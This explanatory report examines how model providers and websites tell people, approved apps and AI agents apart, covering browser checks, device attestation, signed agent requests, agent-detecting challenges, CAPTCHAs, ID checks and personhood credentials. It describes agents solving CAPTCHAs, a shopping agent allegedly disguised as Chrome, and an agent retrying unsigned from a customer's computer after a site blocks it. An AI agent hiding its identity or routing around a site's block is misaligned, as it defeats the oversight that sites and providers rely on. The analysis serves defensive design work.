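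One capable programmer can work out how to pass a check and put the result in an open-source tool, which thousands of people can then use without any skill. If this takes 50 hours and 5,000 people use the tool, that is 36 seconds of work per user. A check like this is still useful if the provider can change it with less work than others need to adapt, or if most people give up when their tool breaks for a week. Open-source tools are also exposed to legal demands, like those Anthropic sent to OpenCode, because a popular project has known maintainers who can't easily hide what their code does.

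A user can also automate the approved application without tampering with the check. Embedding a secret in the application does not prevent this, because the approved application really did send the request.

### Checks in the browser

Many people use AI models through a chat window on a company's website. The company keeps the API key on its server and pays for each answer, so anyone who can send requests to that server can use the model at the company's expense. Vercel, which hosts websites, calls this "inference theft" and describes attackers who disguise a company's chatbot as an ordinary model API and resell access to it. One group did this with the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle so that a coding agent could use it.

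Vercel recommends BotID, a product it sells. When a visitor opens the page, a script examines the browser for signs of automation and attaches the evidence to each request. Before calling the model, Vercel's server uses BotID to classify the request as human or bot, and rejects requests from bots. The visitor doesn't have to solve a puzzle. Vercel argues that image puzzles no longer help, because the models that attackers want to steal can solve them.

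Vercel reports that on April 12, 2026, requests to the chat assistant in its documentation rose to about ten times the normal level and peaked at 1,300 a minute. The requests came through home internet connections that hid their real source, so limits per network address had little effect. Vercel's own bot detection product, BotID, blocked more than 10,000 requests in the first few minutes, and traffic was back to normal within 24 hours. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Vercel doesn't report how many real visitors BotID turned away or how many bots it missed. The attackers may also have moved to an easier target.

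However, its argument for checking every request is sound. Suppose an attacker pays $1 to get past each check. If the server checks only at the start of a session, an attacker who then makes 100,000 requests pays a thousandth of a cent per request. If the server checks every request, the attacker pays $1 for each one.

Whether that is enough depends on what a request is worth. Vercel estimated that the attack cost it over $10,000 a day at its peak. At 1,300 requests a minute, or about 1.9 million a day, that is roughly half a cent per request. Vercel thinks thieves can profit by reselling at 5 to 10% of the list price, which here would bring in at most about a twentieth of a cent per request. Almost any check costs more than that to defeat. But Vercel says a single prompt to an agent on a leading model can cost $2, which would resell for 10 to 20 cents, and an attacker could spend part of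 that on running a real browser. Vercel claims that defeating a check on every call isn't worthwhile even at high prices, but its figures support this better for cheap requests than for expensive ones.

The model provider doesn't see the result of a website's browser check. It receives a request from the website's server with a valid API key, whether or not the server checked the browser first. Browser checks also don't suit coding agents that run in a terminal, because there is no browser to examine.

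### Attestation by the device

A provider can get stronger evidence if the device holds a key that its owner can't read. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity, which serve mobile apps, rely on security hardware to hold such a key. They produce an attestation, a statement about the app and device that Apple or Google signs and the provider's server can check.

App Attest works as follows:

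1. The app asks the iPhone to create a pair of keys. The private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone's processor, and neither the app nor the owner can copy it out.
2. The app asks the provider's server for a challenge, a random value that the server uses only once.
3. The phone sends Apple a request that includes a hash of the challenge (a short fingerprint computed from it). Apple returns a signed certificate that ties the public key to this app and this challenge.
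4. The provider's server checks Apple's signature, the app's identifier and the challenge, then stores the public key. The challenge prevents someone from reusing an old certificate.
5. For later requests, the phone signs a hash of the request with the private key. The server checks the signature against the stored public key and makes sure that a counter has gone up since the last one. It can include a new challenge each time.

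With Play Integrity, the app sends Google a challenge or a hash of its request to the provider. Google assesses the app and the phone, then returns an encrypted verdict that the app passes to the provider's server. The server decodes the verdict to learn whether the app matches the version that Google Play distributes and whether the phone is a genuine Android device that passes Google's security checks. On recent versions of Android, Google uses a key in the phone's hardware to assess the phone.

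An impostor can't get past these checks by copying the app's code, because a copy on another computer doesn't have the private key. The remaining attacks need a real device. Someone who has broken a phone's protections may be able to make the genuine app sign requests of their choosing, and one phone can then serve many accounts. Apple gives developers an estimate of how many keys a device has recently created, so they can spot a phone that registers hundreds of times. Google's checks can also reject honest users whose phones run an alternative version of Android.

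Neither service would have settled the dispute over Claude Code. Coding agents run in terminals on laptops and rented Linux servers, where the owner can install and change any software and no app store confirms that the program is genuine. A provider could require attestation for its phone app, but if the same subscription also works in a terminal, impostors will imitate the terminal program.

Attestation also doesn't identify who is operating the phone. Google offers an optional warning about other apps that could be controlling the screen, but this wouldn't detect a machine that physically taps it. An agent that is part of the approved app doesn't need to control the screen. If the developer with the failing test had started her agent from an attested phone app, and the app had sent the model requests itself, all 40 requests could have carried valid signatures, including the 39 she didn't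 type.

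## Signed requests and other proofs that an agent is calling

App Attest needs special hardware because the signing key is on a phone that the user controls. An agent that runs in its operator's own cloud doesn't need such hardware, because the operator can keep the key on a server that customers can't access. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are developing Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which agents use such keys to identify themselves in a way that impostors can't copy. It is meant for honest operators and isn't designed to detect agents that pretend to be people.

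### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth builds on RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing parts of an HTTP request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a key directory, a file on its own website.
2. The agent chooses which parts of its request to sign. These must include the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the key directory. It can add others, such as the path of the page.
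3. The agent adds the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key, then signs all of this with the private key.
4. The receiver reads the directory's address from the request and fetches the public key, or uses a copy that it saved earlier. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
5. The receiver checks that the signature hasn't expired. It can also check a nonce, a random value that it accepts only once, to detect a replay, in which someone sends a copy of an old request.

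In simplified form, a signed request to a shop looks like this:

```
GET /shoes/42
Host:             shop.example
Signature-Agent:  agent.example
Signature-Input:  signed parts: host, method, path, signature-agent
                  created 12:00:00, expires 12:01:00
                  key K1, nonce 7Q2, tag web-bot-auth
Signature:        8f3a...
```

Suppose someone finds a copy of this request in the shop's logs. If they change the path to /shoes/43, the rebuilt text no longer matches the signature and the check fails. If they resend the request unchanged at 12:00:30, the signature is still valid, and the shop can detect the reuse only if it has stored the request's nonce. After 12:01:00 the signature has expired, so the copy no longer works.

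The draft allows much looser signatures than this one. An agent may sign only the site's name and the directory's address, and anyone who copies that signature can use it for any page on the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let each receiver decide whether to check nonces.

The body of the request also stays unsigned unless the agent adds a hash of it and signs the hash. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. In August 2025, however, the bot-detection company Castle recorded a signed request with a body from OpenAI's agent. The signature was valid for an hour and covered only the site, method, path and directory address, so it would have stayed valid with a different body, although Castle says that such signatures are tied to the request's content. This gap would be serious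 on a model API, because the whole prompt is in the body.

The protocol isn't finished. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved its first version of the draft on September 1, 2026, according to the history page for the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). That version expires on March 5, 2027, because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates them. The format has changed since Castle's test, in which OpenAI's agent wrote the directory address in an older form. Under the draft, receivers may still accept that form, but agents may no longer send it.

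### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the named directory signed those parts of the request. It doesn't show that the operator is honest or that a customer asked for the request. Anyone with a website can publish a key directory, so a scraper can sign its requests correctly under a name nobody knows, then switch to another name when sites block it. The signature is useful when the receiver already has a reason to trust the name. An impostor can copy ClaudeBot's User-Agent header but couldn't produce a signature with Anthropic's key.

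If someone steals a key, the operator has no quick way to cancel it. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but a receiver that saves directories for a day may accept the thief's requests for another day. Those requests look normal to the receiver. The operator might discover the theft by comparing a site's logs with its own record of what its agents did.

An impostor can also get in without stealing anything if the receiver searches every key it has saved. The impostor can then sign with their own key and name a different operator in the request. The impersonated operator can't detect this, because the receiver never contacts its directory. To prevent it, the receiver has to look for the key in the directory that the request names.

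Legitimate requests can also fail the check, because the directory may be offline or a server between the agent and the site may have rewritten a signed header. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that receivers distinguish an invalid signature from one they couldn't check. If receivers suddenly can't check any requests from one operator, the likely cause is an outage.

### Who signs and who checks

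Cloudflare created a category for "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that an agent qualifies if end users generally direct it, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and it follows Cloudflare's policy. The first group consisted of ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that provide remote browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

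A remote-browser company's signature doesn't identify the customer using the browser. Lee gives the example of Cloudflare's Browser Rendering service, which signs requests for anyone who uses it. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but has a separate signature, so a site can tell which application sent the request. If a request carries only Browser Rendering's signature, the site can identify only the platform.

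Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* is more cautious. It says that only some requests from Google-Agent carry a signature, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent headers. It also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer first and check the signature afterwards, then penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. This is reasonable for serving a product page but not for taking a payment.

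These deployments serve websites. Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it protects, and Google and Castle address their instructions to site owners. None of the three describes a model API that accepts Web Bot Auth signatures, and it is unclear whether any provider does.

A model API would also gain less from the protocol than a website does. Meunier and Major designed it for senders and receivers with no earlier relationship, whereas an API provider has already issued a key to each customer. Unlike an API key, a signature could still identify which company's software sent the request, which was the question in the dispute between Anthropic and OpenCode. However, a coding agent on a laptop would need either a signing key stored there, which the laptop's owner could copy, or a way to get each signature from the operator's server.

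### Agents that don't sign

A valid signature is evidence that a named operator vouches for the request. Meunier and Major point out that most HTTP requests are unsigned, so a site can't infer from a missing signature that a request came from a person, or that an agent is hiding.

Several consumer agents of autumn 2026 use websites through an ordinary browser without identifying themselves. Maynard, who works on security strategy at Akamai, a company that sells bot protection, calls them "silent agents."

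| Agent | Where its browser runs | Signs its requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Dots, normal use | OpenAI's cloud | Yes |
| OpenAI Dots, fallback | The customer's computer | No |
| Meta Muse | Meta's cloud | No |
| Instinct | A cloud desktop | No |

Dots is the most awkward case for a site. According to Maynard, OpenAI tells customers that if a website blocks the cloud browser, they can ask Dots to try again using their own computer. The second attempt comes from the same agent, doing the same task for the same customer, but it has no signature.

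Blocking signed agents can make it harder for a site to tell who is visiting. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits: 600 from people, 200 from agents that sign and 200 from agents that don't. People make up 75% of the 800 unsigned visits. The shop then blocks every signed agent, and half of those agents' visits come back unsigned through their customers' computers. People now make up only 67% of the 900 unsigned visits, and the shop can no longer tell which operator sent the 100 that used to be signed.

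Muse runs on Meta's own machines, so the difficulty of protecting a key on a customer's computer can't explain why its requests are unsigned. An operator may have commercial reasons not to identify its agent if it expects sites to block it. Amazon cut Muse off from its store on September 20, 2026, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on October 13, and other banks imposed their own limits within a week.

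Maynard recommends deciding based on what a request is trying to do. For example, a shop might let any agent browse but examine each checkout for signs of automation. Akamai sells the tools for this, but the advice still makes sense because an agent can do far more damage by paying than by reading. A signature can help an agent through the checkout, but the shop can't require one from everybody because its human customers don't have signatures, so it still needs another way to judge unsigned checkouts.

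### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court over Assistant, an AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon claims that Perplexity first agreed to pause this feature and then brought it back disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

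Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. On March 9, 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon itself hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

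The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction on August 4. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. According to the passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return. Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly. On that basis, the court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim.

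Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, Konnath reported on August 19 in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The September decision settles only the preliminary injunction. The August ruling sent the lawsuit back to the district court, where Amazon can still argue its case.

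The court decided who was accessing Amazon's computers. It did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself, so the ruling doesn't give agents a general right to disguise themselves. Wu notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that Amazon can still block automated traffic or close the accounts of customers who break its terms. A model provider has similar options against its own customers.

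Wu thinks the court reached the right result for a reason that won't last. More and more agents run on their operators' servers, and the court left open whether an operator's control over its agent could count as access in a different case. The operator of Dots, for example, identifies itself when the agent runs in the cloud, where its legal position is less certain, but not when the agent runs on the customer's computer, where the operator is more likely to benefit from the ruling.

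Wu would ask whom the agent is acting for. Courts would presume that an agent has its user's permission to access a site, unless the site can show that the operator used the session for its own purposes. This rule would treat cloud and local agents alike. Wu acknowledges that the site never sees the user's instruction, but answers that it can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest as evidence in a lawsuit. That does not help a site that has to accept or refuse a request within a second.

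### Tying an agent to its principal

A delegation credential, which is a signed statement that a principal has authorised an agent to do certain things, could give the site some of this information in advance. Web Bot Auth doesn't include one. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other protocols. They also warn against tying a signing key to one person, because sites could use the key to track that person.

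Suppose the developer logs in to an identity service and lets her coding agent spend up to $20 on model calls until 6 p.m. The service signs a token that names her, the agent and these limits, and the agent attaches it to every request. The provider checks the service's signature and the expiry time, then confirms that the request is within the limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building such credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that many websites already use for logins.

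The token would show the provider that the developer had authorised all 40 requests, but not which one she typed. Its limits also reduce the harm if someone steals it or a hostile document misleads the agent. A thief could spend at most $20, and only until 6 p.m. But the provider can't tell from the token whether the agent is still doing what she asked, because an agent following instructions in a hostile document sends the same valid token.

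A credential that names the principal gives every site the customer's identity. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) present a design from an August 2026 workshop that avoids this by using pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which records the person or company responsible for it and issues the identifier. "Pairwise" normally means that each site sees a different identifier, so two sites can't combine their records about the same customer. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a license plate. A site can't read the owner's name from the identifier, but it can ask the registry to trace the owner if the agent causes harm.

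The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, including the model it uses, the company that provides it and what its principal has authorised. Sites would check as much as the transaction requires. A shop might ignore the identifier while an agent browses, confirm that one exists before a purchase, and ask for proof of authorisation before a large transfer. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or public body.

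This privacy would slow some investigations. If one customer distilled models from three providers, each provider would see a different identifier, and they would need the registry's help to link them to the same customer. The registry could also be wrong about who is responsible, because the people who opened Claude accounts for a small fee could just as easily register agents for strangers.

Hadfield and colleagues say that an identity system must handle agents that split, merge or run as identical copies. If 1,000 copies share an identifier, a site's operator may mistake them for one very busy agent. If each copy gets its own, the registry has to record which ones belong together. An operator who wants to avoid responsibility may not register an agent at all, and a site that makes identifiers optional will treat that agent like any other unidentified visitor.

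### Proof-of-Agentness

Signatures and delegation credentials don't show that an AI model is involved, because an operator can register an agent and then use its key for a simple script. This matters to services built for agents, such as search tools that a model can call. A script can flood them with junk requests at almost no cost, whereas an agent has to use tokens to decide what to do.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a kind of reverse CAPTCHA for these services. It defines proof-of-agentness as a way to verify that a language model participated in an interaction, meaning that the client used the model's output to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response.

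#### The challenge

In the main test, the service fills a prepared text with randomly chosen names and values, then asks a question about them. One example is a 624-word laboratory report on six substances, followed by a question about which of two receptors had the higher IC50, a measure of how much of a substance it takes to block a biological process. The two values, 0.14 and 8.35, appear among many irrelevant numbers. Because the service chose the values, it can calculate the answer without using a model.

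Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models and two simple scripts. The models answered 772 of 800 correctly (96.5%), with individual scores from 85 to 100. One script, which looked for answers near words from the question, got 21 right, and the other, which looked for fixed sentence patterns, got 4. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per challenge, and their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The server took about a third of a millisecond to create a challenge and check the answer.

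If a client can retry and each attempt is independent, a script that scores 21% has a 69% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce the script's chance to about 1%. But a model that is right 96.5% of the time would then pass only 90% of the time, and the weakest model in the study would pass 61% of the time. Every honest agent would also have to answer three times instead of once.

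These figures don't show how the test would perform against a determined attacker, because the scripts were general-purpose ones not written for these texts. Xu and Li, who prepared 40 texts and 291 questions, warn that someone who sees enough challenges could work out the patterns and write a script to solve them, so the service has to keep replacing the material. Some honest agents would also fail for reasons unrelated to reading. Claude Haiku 5.5 left two questions about food safety unanswered because of its safety filter, and both counted as wrong.

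#### Recognising agents by their behaviour

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a challenge. Twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent made 720 visits to a test shop to put products in a cart. The researchers trained four classifiers on 40 features of the visits, such as clicks, scrolling and pauses, and tested them on a shopping task left out of the training. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy. They identified every human visit correctly, and their only mistakes were confusing bots and agents with each other.

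The result is promising, but the study was small, and its human test visits came from only four people. The researchers held out one task at a time, but the same kinds of bots and agents appeared in both training and testing, so the study doesn't show whether the classifiers would recognise an unfamiliar agent. Two of the four classifiers also mistook about 13% of the bot visits for agents, which would produce many false positives on a busy service.

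#### What passing the test would mean

Passing the challenge is evidence that a language model took part, but it doesn't identify the model, its operator or the principal. A malicious agent passes as easily as a helpful one. Passing also doesn't rule out human involvement, since a person could read the report and answer the question. The study didn't test people on the challenges, though few could read 600 words or more and answer within six seconds.

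A script could answer a model API's challenge by sending it to the same API and returning the model's response. This would meet Xu and Li's definition, since a model took part, but the script could then send its other requests without any model choosing them. As with browser checks, more frequent challenges would raise the cost per request for the script, but also for honest agents.

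## Evidence that a person stands behind an account

Proof-of-Agentness tests whether a language model took part in a request. Services have spent much longer testing for a human, usually when someone opens an account or asks for access to something new. They rely on four main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What a pass shows | When | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | At the puzzle | Time, and refusal if they can't solve it |
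| Payment card or phone number | The applicant could use that card or number | When the provider charges the card or texts a code | Tracking, and refusal if they have neither |
| Identity document and live face | Someone who matched the document seemed to be at the camera | During the check | A company holds their ID and a picture of their face |
| Personhood credential | The device holds a credential that an issuer gave to one distinct person | At enrolment for the person, at each use for the credential | Refusal if no issuer serves them |

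### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA gives the visitor a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs, and the server checks the answer. Some versions also record how the visitor clicks and drags. A visitor who passes can create the account.

Porcelli notes in *Clear Human Web* (2026) that people were already solving CAPTCHAs for strangers in 2010, for as little as a dollar per thousand. Therefore, even when no program can solve a CAPTCHA, a correct answer proves only that some person solved it, and that person may have nothing to do with the account.

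Programs can now solve many CAPTCHA puzzles. Porcelli cites one program that passes every challenge in Google's reCAPTCHAv2 with no more attempts than a person needs. Porcelli also cites a study of seven solving services and six agents that found such defences broadly ineffective.

Agents solve fewer puzzles when the server also checks how they reached the answer. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, such as sliding a piece into a gap or clicking icons in order. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of them when only the answer counted. For eight of the ten kinds, they also ran a version that accepted an answer only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted the puzzle. With this check, Opus's score on those eight kinds fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45%. GPT-5.4 solved 68.5% of the slider puzzles without the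 check and none with it.

A 45% success rate is still a problem for a site that allows retries. If attempts are independent, an agent with three tries would get through 83% of the time. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. Stricter rules about movement would keep more agents out but may also reject people who use assistive software.

New puzzles can help for a while. In tests reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people passed on the first attempt 98.8% of the time, while the agents mostly failed. The agents often found the right part of the page but chose the wrong action, such as clicking Submit when they should have dragged something. However, Porcelli cites a solver that adapts to each new defence within months, and says the puzzles have meanwhile become harder for people.

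A model API provider can require a CAPTCHA at sign-up but, as with browser checks, not for the requests a program sends afterwards.

### Payment cards and phone numbers

A provider checks a phone number by texting a code to it and asking the applicant to enter the code at sign-up. It checks a payment card by charging it or asking the card company whether the card is valid. Neither check shows that each account belongs to a different person, since one person can have several cards and numbers. A company card may also pay for an account that only scripts use.

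*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that software can acquire virtual phone numbers and handle the codes texted to them, and that virtual cards can defeat card checks. It cites an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. Such a wide range suggests that little is known about the trade.

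A foreign number or card doesn't show where the customer is. The WIRED report *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes people in China who use both, along with a VPN to hide their location, to open ChatGPT accounts. Anthropic often suspends Claude users who take the same steps, so it apparently checks other evidence too.

Phone numbers help companies track people across services, and card requirements exclude some people with low incomes. But for a paid API, a card check adds little intrusion because the provider needs payment details anyway.

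### Identity documents and live faces

For a stronger check, the applicant photographs a government ID and takes a live selfie. The provider, or a company it hires, examines the document and compares the selfie with the portrait on it. In some checks, the applicant also strikes a pose on video, to rule out a photograph or an old recording.

By 2024, AI tools could produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a fake driver's licence, according to Adler and colleagues, and criminals could buy photos of real people holding their passports. Lifelike avatars could increasingly copy such poses too. Both the forgeries and the checks have changed since then, so this evidence doesn't show how often forgeries pass today. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages don't give an error rate, and the companies may not notice forgeries that pass the checks.

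#### OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a check called Verified Organization in April 2025. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reports that developers who passed gained access to the most advanced models, and that OpenAI wanted to reduce unsafe use. Applicants needed a government ID from a country that OpenAI's API supports. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) adds that each ID could verify only one organisation within a set period.

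OpenAI has since extended the check. Its *API Organization Verification* explains that a customer may need business verification, identity verification or both before using certain models, features or programs. For business verification, the customer gives the organisation's legal name and address, and possibly a tax number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these details with public records. Identity verification requires a physical ID and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation.

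A customer who fails OpenAI's verification keeps their existing access, but OpenAI's staff can't override the result. In *Organization could not be verified*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer describes trying a passport, a driver's licence and a national ID without success, then emailing a picture of the passport to OpenAI's support address. Another user warns people not to do this, because an outside company, Persona, runs the whole process. Failed checks can therefore lead people to send sensitive documents to addresses not meant to receive them.

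Individual security researchers face a stricter check if they want models with fewer limits on hacking-related work. To join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, they must pass government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that must be present when they log in. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to meet these requirements, according to its *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, a month later than the date in Biometric Update. Those who don't comply return to ordinary access.

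Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that OpenAI may still limit this access when requests come through another company's platform, because OpenAI then has less information about who is using the model and why.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that a privacy policy effective July 8 covers these checks for the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may be asked to verify when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic hasn't said which capabilities these are. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities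 via Persona* reports that the company also hasn't said what share of users will have to pass the check. Anthropic has also added a business version, in which a representative gives the organisation's details and shows their own ID.

Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can view them on Persona's platform, for example during an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them or train models on them. Persona also derives a template of the face's geometry, which counts as biometric data.

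Anthropic's terms have changed since April. In the earlier version, preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, Anthropic said the data stayed between the user, Persona and Anthropic, and promised that Persona would delete it within set limits. The later help page refers to "fraud prevention partners" and leaves data deletion to the privacy policy. Anthropic also used to accept a selfie from a computer's webcam, but now mentions only a phone. It gives no reason, though a phone may make it harder to replace the camera's picture with a generated one.

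An account can be banned even after its owner passes the check. The April version listed signing up from an unsupported location as one reason, so an honest applicant could submit a passport and still lose the account.

Both companies reject digital IDs, including mobile driver's licences. This makes sense if the applicant only photographs a screen, because anyone can display a picture of a licence. But a digital ID can also carry a cryptographic signature from the issuing authority, and a provider that checked the signature would have better evidence than a photo of a plastic card.

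### Personhood credentials

A passport check reveals far more than a provider needs to stop one person from opening 50 accounts. Adler and colleagues, including two lead authors who worked at OpenAI, propose a personhood credential for this purpose. It shows that an issuer believes the holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from that issuer.

The procedure has two stages, enrolment and use:

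1. The person gives the issuer evidence that depends on something in the physical world, such as a passport or an appearance in person. The issuer could be a government or a private organisation.
2. The issuer checks whether it has already given this person a credential. If not, it issues one, and the person's device stores it with a secret value.
3. When a service requests proof, the device computes a pseudonym from the secret and the name of the service.
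4. The device sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the device holds a valid credential and computed the pseudonym correctly from its secret.
5. The service looks up the pseudonym in its records and refuses the request if that person has reached the limit.

The third step can be written as follows, where F is a function whose output reveals nothing useful about the secret:

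$$\text{pseudonym} = F(\text{secret}, \text{service})$$

The same person always gets the same pseudonym at one service, so the service can count or suspend that person's accounts. Other services see different pseudonyms, as with the pairwise identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues describe, but here even the issuer cannot link a person's pseudonyms. A service can give each person a new pseudonym every month by including the month in the calculation.

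If a provider offers 100 free requests a day, someone with 50 phone numbers can open 50 accounts and get 5,000. If the provider requires a personhood credential instead, every sign-up produces the same pseudonym, so the person gets only 100. Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist so that no single one can decide who counts as a person. The limit then rises with the number of issuers the provider accepts, so this person could get 300 requests with three issuers.

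The design relies on AI systems' inability to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. A better image model doesn't help an attacker forge the credential, although it could help at enrolment if the issuer accepts photographs of documents.

Unlinkability is less useful at a paid API, where the customer's card usually reveals who they are. A personhood credential would be more useful for free accounts, or as a replacement for a passport check whose only purpose is to limit how many accounts each person can open. It doesn't help a provider enforce regional restrictions, because these depend on facts that the credential hides.

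#### Systems in use and in preparation

World, a private project, enrols people by scanning their irises with its own device. Porcelli reports that, by its own count, World has verified about 18 million people. It is the largest personhood system in his comparison, but a service that accepts only World's credential excludes anyone who won't let a company scan their eyes.

EU countries must offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet contains a set of identity data that is unique within the country, and a European Commission paper suggests that users could show they are human by proving they hold this data. Porcelli proposes that an issuer check the wallet and give its owner a fixed number of anonymous tokens to spend at websites. But the current design lets one person have several pseudonyms at the same issuer, and delete one to get another, so one person could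 exceed the limit.

The tokens would use Privacy Pass, an existing standard in which an issuer signs a token without seeing its contents, so it can't recognise the token later. *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) explains how a user can also build a website's name and a date into a credential without the issuer seeing them, so that the credential works only on that site and date. Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' network addresses. These tokens show that a device passed an earlier check, such as a CAPTCHA, but not that it belongs to a distinct person. They are also hard to withdraw. If someone receives 100 tokens and misbehaves with the first, the issuer can't cancel the other 99.

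Mozilla is working with Cloudflare on a more flexible system called PACT. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes the system as a response to sites that treat people with VPNs or private windows as bots. A company that already knows the user vouches for them, and the site can raise or lower their limits over time without learning who they are, according to CyberInsider. The company might vouch based on an account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user.

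None of these systems reaches everyone. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. The EU wallet also gives governments new power over their residents, because a state can stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data. Cloudflare, which supports anonymous credentials, warns that once sites can easily request such proofs, they may start to require others, such as proof of an approved device or a Google account.

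### The thousandth request

Suppose the developer with the failing test showed her passport and face to her provider in April, and her account sends a request in October. The provider's verification record is the same whether she typed the request, her agent sent it while she slept, she lent her login to a colleague, or she sold the account in May.

Even a perfect check at registration doesn't show who controls the account later. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that personhood systems control only who gets in, and that their guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential. Suppose a provider verifies 10,000 accounts, and each month 2% of those still with their original owners change hands. After a year, more than 2,100 would belong to someone the provider never checked.

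Repeating the check can reduce this number. If the provider asks for a new selfie every three months and closes the accounts that fail, fewer than 600 accounts would be controlled by someone other than the original owner at any time. This assumes that the original owners don't help. An owner who is renting out an account can come back to take the selfie and then let the renter keep using it.

World has drafted a way to check the person at the time of use, described in *BioBind* (2026). Software on a protected cloud server compares the user's face with the one from enrolment and signs the result. The user's device then ties that result to their credential and to a fresh challenge from the service, so nobody can reuse an old result. This would be good evidence that the enrolled person was present for one particular action, such as confirming a bank transfer. It would be unsuitable for a coding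 session, because the developer would have to have her face checked 40 times in 20 minutes, and the results still wouldn't show that she had chosen what her agent did next.

OpenAI's hardware keys are a less intrusive compromise. A buyer can't log in with only the password, so the seller must also hand over the key. But the key is checked at login, not before each request, and it works for anyone who holds it.

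Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a service may struggle to tell when a verified user has handed an account to an AI agent. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours. They still think verification is worth having because it limits the scale of abuse. For example, a scammer limited to one verified profile on a dating site can give it to an agent, but he would be much less successful than with a hundred profiles.

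Bans also become more effective when each account must be verified by a person who has never verified one before. If a provider closes ten of an abuser's accounts every day, the abuser needs 3,650 new people a year to replace them, whereas an abuser who needs only a new phone number for each account can keep replacing them indefinitely.

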